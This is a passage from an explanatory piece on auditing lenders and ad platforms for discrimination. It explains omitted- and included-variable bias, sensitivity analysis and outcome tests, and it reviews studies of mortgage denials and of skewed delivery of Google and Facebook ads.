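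The 2019 file held more than 17 million records. The reporters kept 2,433,071 of them, all applications for conventional loans (ones that the government doesn't insure) to buy a home the applicant would live in. They fitted a logistic regression with 17 variables, including race, income, age, loan amount, property value, both ratios and some facts about the lender and the neighbourhood. The study reported that lenders were 1.8 times as likely to deny black applicants as white applicants who were alike on the other variables. The figure was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants. The Markup also ran the model for individual lenders and named seven with especially wide gaps.

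These figures appear to be odds ratios, which slightly exaggerate how much more likely a denial is. The odds of denial are the number of denials divided by the number of approvals. If a lender denies 5% of white applicants, an odds ratio of 1.8 means it denies 8.7% of comparable black applicants, which is 1.7 times the rate and a gap of 3.7 percentage points. If it denies 10% of white applicants, the same odds ratio means it denies 16.7% of comparable black applicants, a gap of 6.7 points.

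Four trade associations replied that the study still lacked credit scores and credit histories. One of the seven named lenders, Fairway Independent Mortgage Corporation, said its own analysis, which included credit characteristics, showed no significant racial disparity, but The Markup could not test this. Martinez lists the missing scores as a limitation. He reports a median credit score of 724 for black applicants and about 35 points higher for white applicants, among those seeking conventional loans small enough for the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. He notes that the federal consumer finance regulator had found racial gaps even with credit scores held constant.

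### The same market with credit scores

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, three economists in the Federal Reserve System, had access to the confidential version of the same records. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2025), they conclude that differential treatment of minority applicants plays a smaller part in mortgage denials than earlier research suggested. Their working paper (2024), which sets out the analysis in detail, covers almost 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied 18% of black, 11% of Hispanic, 10% of Asian and 8% of white applicants. The average credit score was 685 for black applicants and 726 for white applicants.

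Besides credit scores, the confidential file contains a recommendation from an automated underwriting system, a program that estimates a loan's risk and checks the loan against the rules of a government-backed mortgage scheme. Lenders can override the recommendation. The economists compared applicants who had the same recommendation and were alike in credit score, both ratios, income, loan amount, county, month, lender and type of loan. The remaining gaps, which they call excess denials, were 2.0 percentage points for black applicants, 1.4 for Asian applicants and 0.9 for Hispanic applicants.

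| | Public data | Confidential data |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2019 | 2018 and 2019 |
| Applications | 2.4 million | 9 million |
| Loans | Conventional, to buy a home | Conventional and government-backed, to buy or refinance, 30-year fixed rate |
| Credit scores | No | Yes |
| Scale of the result | Odds ratio | Percentage points |
| Black applicants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Latino or Hispanic applicants | 1.4 | 0.9 |
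| Asian applicants | 1.5 (with Pacific Islanders) | 1.4 |

The last three rows are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. A gap of 2.0 points on top of an 8% denial rate makes a denial about 1.25 times as likely. The samples also differ. The closest match to The Markup's sample is a subset of the Federal Reserve economists' data, conventional home-purchase loans within the size limit. Lenders denied 5.1% of all applicants in that subset, and the excess for black applicants was 1.5 points. At a denial rate of about 5%, The Markup's odds ratio corresponds to an excess of 3.7 points.

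The difference between 3.7 and 1.5 can't be attributed to credit scores alone, because the economists also used the software's recommendation, compared people who had applied to the same lender, and left out loans with unusual terms and applications that hadn't gone through the main government-related systems. They measured debt-to-income ratios almost to the percentage point, while The Markup sorted them into four bands, much as ProPublica had sorted ages. Still, the comparison leaves little doubt that the public data make the unexplained gap look larger than it is.

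### The omitted-variable formula

For an ordinary linear regression, there is an exact formula for what a missing factor does to the result. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, write the bias as the product of two numbers:

estimated gap = gap with the factor included + (γ × δ)

Here γ is how much the outcome changes per unit of the missing factor, and δ is how much the groups differ in that factor. Both are defined among people who are alike on the variables already in the regression.

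Suppose a lender treats every applicant the same, and each extra point of credit score lowers the chance of a denial by 0.1 percentage points. Black applicants have scores 40 points lower on average than white applicants with the same income and debts. An auditor who can't see the scores compares the two groups and finds a gap in denial rates of (−0.1) × (−40) = 4 percentage points. The gap appears even though there is no disparate treatment, and collecting more applications would only make the auditor more confident in it.

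The bias disappears if either number is zero. Lenders may rely heavily on credit scores, but leaving scores out causes no bias if the groups have the same scores once the other variables are accounted for. The Markup's regression also controlled for income and debt, which are related to credit scores, so it had probably already adjusted for part of the difference in scores.

Bhutta and colleagues illustrate the formula by adding controls in stages. This table includes applications that never went through the software, so the initial gaps are wider than in their main analysis. The figures are differences from white applicants' denial rates, in percentage points.

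| Controls, each row adding to the one above | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| County, month, loan amount, income, co-applicant | 8.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Credit score | 5.0 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Loan-to-value and debt-to-income ratios | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Lender | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Adding credit scores reduces the gap for black applicants by 3.4 points, close to the 4 points in the invented example. For Asian applicants, however, the first set of controls nearly triples the raw gap of 1.2 points, because they had higher incomes than white applicants and would have been denied less often based on income alone. An omitted factor can therefore hide a disparity as well as create one.

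The order of the rows affects how much each control seems to explain. If credit scores had come last, they would have taken off fewer points, since the other controls would already have accounted for some of the same gap. The auditor's concern is the gap that remains in the bottom row and whether a factor nobody recorded would shrink it further.

### Two checks for factors that nobody recorded

Even the confidential file lacks some factors that lenders consider, such as an applicant's cash reserves or time in the current job. Bhutta and colleagues looked for traces of such factors in two ways.

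The underwriting software provided the first. Its rules forbid the use of race, ethnicity or neighbourhood, but it does use some facts that are missing from the file. The economists ran their regression again with the software's recommendation as the outcome instead of the lender's decision. Among applicants who looked alike in the file, the software was 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approval for black applicants than for white ones. Since the software cannot use race, the gap must come from something else that the file doesn't contain. This works rather like a noise control, because it shows how large a racial gap the regression finds for software that has no access to race.

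The gap in recommendations was widest at low credit scores, where lenders' excess denials of black applicants were also highest. For Hispanic and Asian applicants the gaps were 0.0 and 0.2 points, so this check offers almost no explanation for those groups' excess denials. The main regression already compares applicants with the same recommendation, so the factors behind the 1.5 points can explain excess denials only if lenders apply stricter standards than the software does.

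In their second check, the economists looked for those stricter standards. They estimated how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was by how much more often than average it denied white applicants with a given set of characteristics. They used only white applicants so that any discrimination against minorities would not affect the measure. The correlation between a lender's strictness and its excess denials was 0.63 for black applicants, 0.65 for Asian applicants and 0.50 for Hispanic applicants. The excess for black applicants was 0.7 points in the most lenient third of lenders and 3.8 points in the strictest third.

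The measure would be useless if stricter lenders attracted riskier applicants, but the software rated their applicants no riskier than other lenders'. Loans from stricter lenders also fell into arrears less often, even among borrowers with similar credit scores and ratios, which suggests that these lenders were screening for real risks outside the file. The economists concluded that unrecorded risk explains at least part of the excess denials, and so that the 1 to 2 points overstate disparate treatment.

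The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because discrimination could produce it too. Suppose there are no unrecorded differences between the groups, and every lender demands slightly more from black applicants. If the quality of applications follows a normal curve, and the extra demand is a tenth of a standard deviation, a lenient lender that denies 2.3% of white applicants will deny 2.9% of black ones. A strict lender that denies 15.9% of white applicants will deny 18.4% of black ones. The gap grows from 0.6 to 2.5 points, although both lenders discriminate equally, because more applicants are near the strict lender's cut-off. The software check provides separate evidence of unrecorded differences for black applicants but not for Hispanic or Asian applicants, so the cause of the latter groups' excess denials is much less certain.

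The software also helped the economists avoid a false positive. Excess denials were somewhat higher in places where people made more Google searches containing racist terms, but the software's recommendations showed the same pattern, even though the software has no information about race or place. A reporter with only the lenders' decisions might well have published the correlation as evidence of prejudice.

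If unexplained gaps rise with strictness, as these findings suggest, The Markup's ranking of seven lenders by their gaps partly reflects how strict they are. A high place on the list therefore does not prove that a company discriminates.

### How strong would the missing factor have to be?

Most auditors never get the confidential file, but they can still use the formula in reverse to work out what a missing factor would have to look like to explain their result. This is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose an auditor finds a gap of 2 percentage points and suspects that cash reserves explain it. If having too little cash raises the chance of a denial by 10 points, the share of applicants who are short of cash would have to be 20 points higher among black applicants than among otherwise similar white applicants. If it raises the chance by 20 points, the share would have to be only 10 points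 higher. A mortgage underwriter could say whether either combination is believable, which is easier than saying whether any factor is missing.

Cinelli and Hazlett condense this into a single figure, the robustness value. It is the smallest share of the remaining variation, in both the outcome and group membership, that a missing factor would have to explain in order to reduce the estimate to zero. "Remaining" means left over after the other controls. Anyone can calculate it from a published regression. Let t be the estimate divided by its standard error and df the degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of observations minus the number of variables). Then:

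f = |t| / √df

robustness value = ½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

A gap that is 20 times its standard error is almost certainly not due to chance, but its robustness to overlooked factors depends on the size of the dataset. With 900 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is 48%, and it is hard to imagine an overlooked factor that strong. With 9 million, about the size of the Federal Reserve economists' data, it is 0.7%. Adding applications improves statistical validity but not internal validity, so a result from a large dataset can be extremely significant and still easy to overturn.

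A robustness value of 0.7% does not by itself settle whether the result holds. Individual loan decisions are hard to predict, so even an important factor may explain only a small share of the variation in them. The value also describes a factor linked equally strongly to the outcome and to group membership. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains that a factor with a weaker link to the outcome could still overturn the result if its link to group membership were stronger.

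To judge what is plausible, researchers often compare the missing factor with one they have measured. Controlling for credit scores reduced the gap for black applicants by 3.4 points, so a missing factor with about 60% as much influence would remove the last 2 points. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that such informal comparisons can mislead, because omitting a factor also distorts the estimates for the factors that are present, and they propose formal bounds instead. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2022), in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, point out that several common methods also have problems when the missing factor is correlated with the controls, which is normal in lending, since people with higher incomes tend to have more savings.

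Researchers have extended the approach beyond linear regression. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2022), for example, derives limits on the bias for a wide range of machine-learning estimates. Judging what is plausible has proved harder to formalise. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of unsolved problems in causal inference, includes the use of expert knowledge in sensitivity analysis among them.

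### Controlling for too much

An auditor who controls for everything available makes the opposite error. In 1955 the Duke Power Company in North Carolina began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the US Supreme Court held that the rule was unlawful because the diploma had little to do with doing the job well. An analyst who compared black and white employees with the same schooling would have found a smaller gap, or none, and missed the rule's effect. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) retell the case in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* and, following the legal scholar Ian Ayres, call the error included-variable bias.

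They show how large it can be with records of 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the minority groups. Controlling for everything the officers recorded reduced that ratio to 1.2. But some of those details may have differed by race while having little to do with whether a person was carrying a weapon.

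To find out which figure to trust, Jung and colleagues built an artificial dataset from the real one, where race played no direct part in the decision to frisk. The regression with every control showed almost no racial gap, which was correct as a test of disparate treatment. But among people equally likely to be carrying a weapon, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for black people and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people as for white people. The simulated officers relied on signs that were more common among minorities and didn't justify the extra frisks. In the real data too, the gaps among people of similar risk were substantially larger than those in the regression with every control.

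Which controls belong in an audit therefore depends on what the audit is meant to estimate. Bhutta and colleagues wanted to know whether lenders treat people with identical files differently because of race, so it made sense to control for whatever lenders could see. They say they do not examine disparate impact. The Apple Card inquiry is harder to defend on this point because the New York State Department of Financial Services reported no disparate impact after comparing women and men with equivalent credit characteristics. That comparison cannot detect unequal results that arise through the credit characteristics themselves.

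The Markup's regression may contain both errors. It lacked credit scores, which probably made the gap for black applicants too large. It also controlled for the proportion of white residents in the neighbourhood. If lenders avoid black neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining, that control removes part of the discrimination from the estimate. In the confidential data, comparing applicants within the same small neighbourhood reduced the gap only from 2.7 to 2.3 points, so the second error is probably the smaller one.

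Credit scores are the most disputed control in lending, partly because they record how lenders have treated people in the past. The New York regulator gave the example of payday lenders (firms that make small, expensive, short-term loans), which often report customers who fail to repay but seldom those who do, so their customers can damage their credit records but have little chance to improve them. The regulator also cited Wells Fargo's 2012 settlement, which came after federal investigators found that the bank had steered black and Latino borrowers into subprime mortgages while offering better loans to white borrowers with similar qualifications. People are more likely to default on a subprime loan, and a default lowers their score. If a lender later denies them credit because of that score, an auditor who controls for the score would count the denial as justified.

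Credit scores are also less accurate for some groups. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used the credit records of 50 million Americans to test how well scores predict default. To estimate how rejected mortgage applicants would have behaved, they checked whether those people kept up payments on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards. By a standard measure, scores were 7% worse at separating people who default from people who don't among minority applicants, and 9% worse among low-income applicants. Building separate models for each group hardly helped. Much of the inaccuracy came from the records themselves, which more often contained few loans or only a few years of history for these groups.

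When a credit score is noisy, a reliable borrower with a thin file may have the same middling score as someone who is a poor risk. A lender who sees only the score will turn both down. Blattner and Nelson estimated that if scores were equally precise for everyone, the gap in approval rates between minority and other applicants would shrink by about half. A regression that holds the score constant cannot detect this, because it treats everyone with the same score as equally creditworthy.

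While processing an application, lenders can also influence the variables an auditor controls for. They often attributed their excess denials to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. Bhutta and colleagues point out that these problems could result from lenders giving minority applicants less help. In a national survey, black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than comparable white borrowers to report having to redo paperwork because of processing delays. If a loan officer's neglect makes an application look weaker, controlling for that weakness hides the effect of the neglect. The economists tested for one version of this problem, lenders understating minority borrowers' incomes, and found no sign of it.

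### Default rates among approved borrowers

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which might avoid the argument about controls by looking at what happens after the loan. If a lender sets a higher standard for black applicants, only the safest of them will get loans, and they should then default less often than white borrowers. Equal default rates would suggest that the lender applies the same standard to both groups. The auditor needs only a record of who repaid, not credit scores. Tobias Peter and Edward Pinto of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, used default data in their critique of The Markup's study.

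The outcome test can mislead because a default rate is an average over all approved borrowers, while the approval threshold affects those who barely meet it. In an example from Jung and colleagues, a lender approves anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying, whatever their race. White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance, and black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. Approved white borrowers therefore repay 95% of the time and approved black borrowers 99%, so the outcome test wrongly indicates discrimination against black applicants.

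The test can also miss real discrimination. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment from white applicants and 94% from black applicants. Half of its white borrowers have a 99% chance of repaying and half have a 91% chance. Some black applicants have a 95% chance and get loans, while others have a 91% chance and don't. Borrowers of both races then repay 95% of the time, even though the lender refuses black applicants who are as likely to repay as some of the white applicants it accepts.

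A better comparison would use only marginal borrowers, but an ordinary list of approved loans doesn't identify them. Blattner and Nelson identified them using the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law under which regulators examine whether banks are serving all parts of their local communities. Banks approve more loans shortly before an examination. They would otherwise have narrowly refused these additional borrowers, whose default rate therefore shows the risk at the margin. An auditor would need detailed credit records and a similar temporary rise in approvals to do the same.

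Default is also a poor measure of a lender's profit or loss. The government guarantees many American mortgages, so a default may cost the lender little, and a borrower who repays early can be less profitable than one who takes the full term. Even a perfect comparison of marginal borrowers would miss one kind of disparate treatment. Suppose a lender notices that, among applicants with the same file, black borrowers default slightly more often, and sets a stricter standard for all black applicants until the marginal default rates are equal. The outcome test would not detect this, although the lender is using race to decide who gets a mortgage, which the Fair Housing Act has prohibited since 1968.

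## Online ads: several causes of one skewed outcome

Who sees an online ad depends on the advertiser, its competitors, the platform and the users, whereas a bank that denies a mortgage makes the decision itself, even if outsiders can't see all its reasons. An auditor of ads can therefore show that women saw a job ad less often than men, and even that the gender on their profiles caused the difference, without learning whose choice was responsible.

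### How an ad reaches a person

An advertiser writes the ad, chooses which users may see it (the targeting) and sets a budget. Each time a page has room for an ad, the platform holds an auction among the ads whose targeting includes the person viewing the page. On Meta's platforms, which include Facebook, the highest bid doesn't always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

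total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Most advertisers set only an overall budget, and Meta then bids for them without reporting the individual bids.

Suppose an employer would pay 50 cents for a click, and the platform expects 2% of the people who see the job ad to click. If we ignore the quality score, showing the ad once is worth 1 cent. The job ad competes with a shop's ad, and each row of the table gives a different reason why more men than women might see the job ad. The values are in cents.

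| Source of the skew | Job ad, for a man | Job ad, for a woman | Shop's ad, for a man | Shop's ad, for a woman | Who sees the job ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | 1.0 | Not entered | 0.8 | 0.8 | Men only |
| Rival bids | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Men only |
| Predicted engagement | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Men only |
| Users' own behaviour | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Both, but mostly men if men use the site more |

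The targeting row is the only one in which the employer chose the skew. Several of these causes can operate together, and an auditor can't tell from the final audience how much each contributed. In 2019 Facebook stopped letting advertisers target job, housing and credit ads by gender, as part of a settlement of several lawsuits. That removed one direct way to skew the audience but left the other three causes in place.

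### Arrest-record ads beside rare names

*Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) reports that a search for the name Latanya Sweeney brought up an ad suggesting that she had been arrested. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, which sells public records, had no arrest record for her. Sweeney then searched for 2,184 names on two websites. On the one that carried more ads, a first name given mostly to black babies was 25% more likely to bring up an ad suggesting an arrest than a name given mostly to white babies.

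The gap was wider between some individual names. On one of the sites, names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine produced arrest ads in 81% to 86% of searches, while names such as Geoffrey, Jill and Emma did so in 23% to 29%. These names can't be typical, because they would make an arrest ad about three times as likely for a black-identifying name, a larger difference than the overall figures show. One exception to the pattern was Dustin, a name given mostly to white babies, which produced arrest ads in at least 81% of searches on both sites.

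The company held arrest records for people named Jill Foley, Jill Schneider and Jill James, but searches for those names brought up neutral ads. This is evidence against one innocent explanation, that the company advertised arrests for names that had arrest records.

Several parties could still have caused the pattern. An advertiser gives Google a list of searches to match, several versions of its ad and a bid, and Google's system decides what to display. Instant Checkmate said it had supplied the same texts for groups of last names and hadn't distinguished between first names. If so, the difference arose after the company submitted its ads. Perhaps people clicked more often on the arrest version beside black-identifying names, and Google's system learned to show it there. Sweeney could see which ads appeared but not who clicked on them, and she left open whether the company, Google or society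 was to blame.

In *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2024) studied the question by becoming advertisers. They combined Sweeney's 62 first names with 14 common last names, dropped three combinations that belonged to well-known people, and ran a separate Google campaign for each of the remaining 865. The campaigns all ran at the same time, for six weeks in 2019, with the same ad for jobs in the federal government and the same maximum bid of $10 per click. Because Google gives advertisers data that it doesn't show to people who search, Lambrecht and Tucker could see how often the ad appeared in each campaign, how many people clicked on it and whether Google would still show it.

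| | Black-associated names | White-associated names |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly searches per name | 4,618 | 13,011 |
| Average times each ad appeared | 13 | 88 |
| Click rate | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| Campaigns with a quality score from Google | 74% | 95% |
| Campaigns still eligible to appear after six weeks | 22% | 11% |

The click rates are almost the same, so differences in how people responded can't explain why twice as many of the campaigns for Black-associated names kept running. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that Google has to show an ad a certain number of times before it can judge the ad's quality. Hardly anyone looking up a person wanted a government job, and whenever Google scored this ad, it scored it low. People search for the white-associated names more often, so Google gave the ad a low score sooner for those names and stopped showing it.

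Suppose Google needs to show a poor ad 100 times before rejecting it. Those 100 showings reach 3% of searchers for a name with 3,000 searches and 33% for a name with 300. Which group seems worse off therefore depends on what is measured. Over the six weeks, the ad appeared far more often beside white-associated names, but at the end, someone searching for a Black-associated name was more likely to see it.

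The regressions support this explanation but do not rule out others. On its own, a Black-associated name raised the chance that a campaign was still eligible by 11.1 percentage points. Controlling for search volume and the number of times the ad had appeared reduced this to 4.6 points, which is not statistically significant. The standard error is 2.8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to one of about 10 points. Competitors' bids explained less of the gap, which was still 6.5 points when Lambrecht and Tucker controlled for the estimated bid needed to reach the first page of results but not for search volume.

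These campaigns show that slow learning can keep an unpopular ad beside Black-associated names without anyone intending it. It is harder to say whether slow learning produced Sweeney's result. Sweeney compared different versions of one company's ads, whereas Lambrecht and Tucker ran a single version of an unrelated ad years later. For slow learning to explain the arrest ads, people must have clicked on the arrest version less than on the neutral one, so that Google dropped it from common names first. If people clicked on it more, Google would have learned to favour it beside common names, which are more often white. Nobody outside the companies has those click rates. Lambrecht and Tucker accept that other factors may have contributed, including deliberate policies by the advertisers.

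A partial check would be to compare Black-associated and white-associated names in Sweeney's data that people search for equally often. If the gap in arrest ads persisted, slow learning couldn't be the whole explanation. Lambrecht and Tucker made this comparison in their own data and found that, among names with about 550 searches a month, the gap in eligibility was 3.3 points, about the size of its standard error.

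They also ran a small second test, with an ad offering information on employment discrimination to people who searched for "discrimination" and the name of a faith. Within a day, Google had given the campaigns for "jewish" and "muslim" a low quality score, after 18 and 20 showings. Most of the others had appeared at most twice and remained eligible. The people who searched most lost access to a useful ad soonest, so the effect depends on how often people search, not on their group's size in the population. But this conclusion rests on two rejected campaigns. A third, for "christian", stayed eligible after 25 showings because two people had clicked.

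### AdFisher and the permutation test

Sweeney varied the search and Lambrecht and Tucker controlled the ad, while Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, controlled the settings and behavior of simulated users. Their program, AdFisher, opens browsers with no history, randomly assigns each one to a group, makes it behave in a certain way and records the ads it receives. In their best-known experiment, AdFisher set the gender on Google's Ad Settings page to male for half of 1,000 simulated users and to female for the other half. All of them then visited 100 websites about employment and collected ads from the *Times of India* website.

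Ordinary significance tests assume that observations are independent, which is doubtful for ads. The simulated users share the same pool of advertisers, so showing an ad to one user may leave less of the advertiser's budget for showing it to the next. Datta and colleagues used a permutation test, which relies only on the random assignment of the gender setting. If the setting made no difference, every user would have received the same ads under the other label, so the analyst can shuffle the labels many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

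In a test with four male and four female simulated users, each male might see more ads for well-paid jobs than any female. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight users male, and only one gives that label to the four who saw the most of these ads. The probability of this split by chance (the p-value) is therefore 1/70, or about 1.4%.

AdFisher's computer could run only ten simulated users at a time, and ads change from hour to hour. The program therefore ran 100 blocks of ten and shuffled the gender labels only within each block, so that changes in the ads over time couldn't be mistaken for an effect of gender. Researchers who search thousands of ads for one that differs between groups will also find one by chance. To avoid this, AdFisher trained a classifier on 900 of the users to guess a user's gender from the ads, then tested it on the other 100.

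The classifier was correct 93% of the time. Ten blocks allow about 10²⁴ ways of shuffling the labels, so the program tried a random sample of one million. The p-value was 0.0000053, the value the method gives when none of the million shuffles does as well as the real labels. Correcting for the five gender experiments raised it to 0.0000265. The ads that best identified male users came from a career-coaching service for jobs paying more than $200,000. They appeared 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

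Two months later, in July 2014, Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no significant difference. The classifier was right only 55% of the time, and 57% in a repeat on the *Guardian*'s website. The coaching service had almost stopped advertising, and its ads appeared 48 times instead of 2,170. All 48 went to male users, which is consistent with the first result, but the repeat shows how much that result depended on one advertiser in one month.

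The experiment has strong internal validity for the claim that the gender setting changed the ads, but it can't show who made the setting matter. The coaching service might have asked Google to show its ads to men, or targeted interests that are more common among men. Google's software might have predicted that men were likelier to click. Other advertisers might have outbid the service for women. Any of these could have produced the same counts of 1,852 and 318, because they all come into play after the user's gender is set, and Datta and colleagues could change only the user. They suggest that Google or the advertiser could investigate further, since each has enough information to audit the other.

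Another of their experiments shows that even the treatment can be ambiguous. Simulated users who had visited the 100 most popular websites on substance abuse later received 3,309 ads for one rehabilitation centre, while a control group received none. Google may have inferred an interest in substance abuse, but the centre's own website was among the 100, so the centre may simply have been advertising to people who had visited its site. The experiment shows that browsing those sites changed the ads, but not which part of the browsing mattered.

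### The price of reaching women

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, had earlier found evidence that competition from other advertisers can skew who sees an ad. They worked with a website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics to run the same Facebook ad in 191 countries, targeting both men and women over 18. Over 20% more men than women saw it, and the gap was particularly wide among people in their prime working years.

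The advertiser hadn't asked for the ad to reach more men, so targeting can be ruled out. Lambrecht and Tucker also present evidence that there were enough women on the site. To check whether the system had learned local attitudes, they compared the results with national figures on women's education, employment and general inequality, and found no relationship. Price did fit the results. In data they collected separately, advertisers pay more to reach women than men, and the difference is particularly large at the ages where women missed out on the science ad most. An online retailer's records suggest a reason: women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to buy something. Shops therefore bid more to reach women, and an advertiser that makes the same low bid for everybody wins more auctions for men.

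The evidence against predicted engagement as an explanation is weaker. Among people who saw the ad, women were more likely than men to click on it, which Lambrecht and Tucker take to rule out that the system had learned that women weren't interested. But this comparison covers only people the system selected, the same weakness as in comparing default rates among approved borrowers. If Facebook showed the ad only to the women it predicted would be most interested, they would click often even if it predicted low interest from most women.

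Lambrecht and Tucker call their study a field test because they didn't randomise anything. Their price data came from outside the campaign, and their main argument for competition is that it fits the pattern better than the alternatives they considered. They also ran similar ads on three other platforms, and more men than women saw them on all three. When they tried to even out the audience with separate campaigns for men and women, the platform refused the ad, because American law forbids aiming a job ad at one sex.

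### Paired ads

If women cost more to reach, an advertiser that spends more should have a larger share of women among the people it reaches. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Discrimination through optimization* by running the same Facebook ad for the same target audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached at very low budgets and less than 45% at high ones. Because only the budget varied, this is better evidence for the effect of competition than the 191-country test. The result also means that a small employer can reach a more male audience than a large one running an identical ad.

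To look for causes other than competition, Ali and colleagues simultaneously ran pairs of ads that had different content but the same budget and targeting. Rival bids, the time of day and the mix of people online may skew who sees an ad, but they should skew both ads in a pair alike. Any difference between the two audiences must then come from the ads' content.

An ad for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% male, and an ad for cosmetics reached one that was over 90% female. The same ads had reached audiences that were 48% and 40% male, respectively, when they had no text or pictures and contained little more than a link. Adding headlines and text changed little, but adding the pictures restored almost all of the difference. In another test, the researchers let both ads run for six and a half hours and then swapped the pictures, and the proportions of men and women reversed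 within an hour.

Two explanations remained. Facebook might have analysed the pictures itself, or its system might have learned from differences in how men and women clicked. The speed of the reversal favours the first explanation, and click rates for men and women hadn't changed significantly after the swap. To remove human responses altogether, the researchers made pictures of stereotypically male and female subjects about 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the file still held the original image. They checked this by sending the ads to themselves. When the ads were open to all adult Facebook users in the United States, the invisible "male" pictures reached an audience about 60% male and the invisible "female" ones an audience about 45% male. The visible versions had much the same results. Since people couldn't tell the white squares apart, Facebook's software must have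 done so.

Ali and colleagues also ran 55 job ads, with five pictures for each of 11 occupations. At the extremes, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. All the ads had the same budget and target audience, so competition for users can't explain the differences. The content of the ads affected who saw them, but these ads ran for a day and people could respond to them, so it is harder than with the transparent pictures to separate the effect of Facebook's predictions from that of people's actual clicks.

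The racial figures need more caution than the gender figures. Facebook reports the gender of the people an ad reaches but not their race, so Ali and colleagues inferred race from location. Using North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, they uploaded a list with only white voters from some parts of the state and only Black voters from others. When Facebook reported where an ad had been shown, they counted viewers in Raleigh as white and viewers in Charlotte as Black.

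This makes race and region impossible to separate. If taxi jobs appeal more to people in Charlotte, for instance, the taxi ad will appear to favour Black users. Running each ad again with the regions reversed addresses this problem. Ali and colleagues did so for their housing ads. An estimated 27% of the people reached by ads for luxury rentals were white, compared with 49% for cheap houses to buy. They didn't reverse the regions for the job ads, so some of the racial difference between the audiences for the lumber and taxi ads could be regional.

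### Jobs with the same qualifications

A platform could defend the result for lumber jobs by saying that more men than women are qualified to do them. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann removed this defence by pairing ads for jobs that need the same qualifications at companies whose workforces differ in gender balance. Delivering pizzas for Domino's takes similar skills to delivering groceries for Instacart, but about 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women.

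On Facebook, the Domino's ad reached a larger share of men than the Instacart ad did. The ad for software engineers at Nvidia, which employs relatively few women, also reached a larger share of men than the one for Netflix, which employs more, and the ad for car sales jobs reached a larger share of men than the one for jewellery sales jobs. The same kinds of pairs showed no such skew on LinkedIn.

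Both ads in a pair faced the same competition and called for the same skills, so neither factor can explain the difference on Facebook. The difference followed the make-up of the existing workforces, as it would if Facebook's system had learned from past behaviour which people respond to which companies. But equally qualified people may not be equally interested. If more women than men shop through Instacart, women may also be more willing to consider working for it, and a system that accurately predicts clicks would produce the same skew. The design therefore rules out a justification based on qualifications, but it doesn't show that Facebook's predictions were wrong. Ruling out that justification may be what matters under a law that prohibits unequal access to job ads.

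### Testing Meta's correction

In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to reduce skew in housing ads. Its Variance Reduction System compares the people an ad is reaching with the people who could have seen it, and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the two closer. Meta reports its results to an outside reviewer. For each ad, the measure of skew is:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

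The eligible share is a group's share of all the ads that the targeted users saw on Meta in the previous 30 days. The delivered share is the group's share of the showings of this ad. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, and men's delivered share is 40%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. The settlement requires Meta to keep the variance below 10% for most housing ads.

Imana and colleagues tested the system by running the same ad twice, once with the system on and once with it off. Meta applies the system to any ad that the advertiser declares to be about housing, so they took six ads for other things, including a hair product, golf, education and insurance, and declared only one copy in each pair to be a housing ad. They ran each ad with three audiences and tested race and gender separately, which made 36 pairs.

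Without the correction, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With the correction, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender variance was below 5% in 15 of the 18 other pairs even without the correction, so there was less to improve. With the correction, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the price of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%.

Meta also says it applies the system to job and credit ads, though the settlement doesn't require this. Imana and colleagues tested the claim with the hair-product ad:

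| How they declared the ad | Black share of the people reached |
|---|---|
| Not in a special category | 60–65% |
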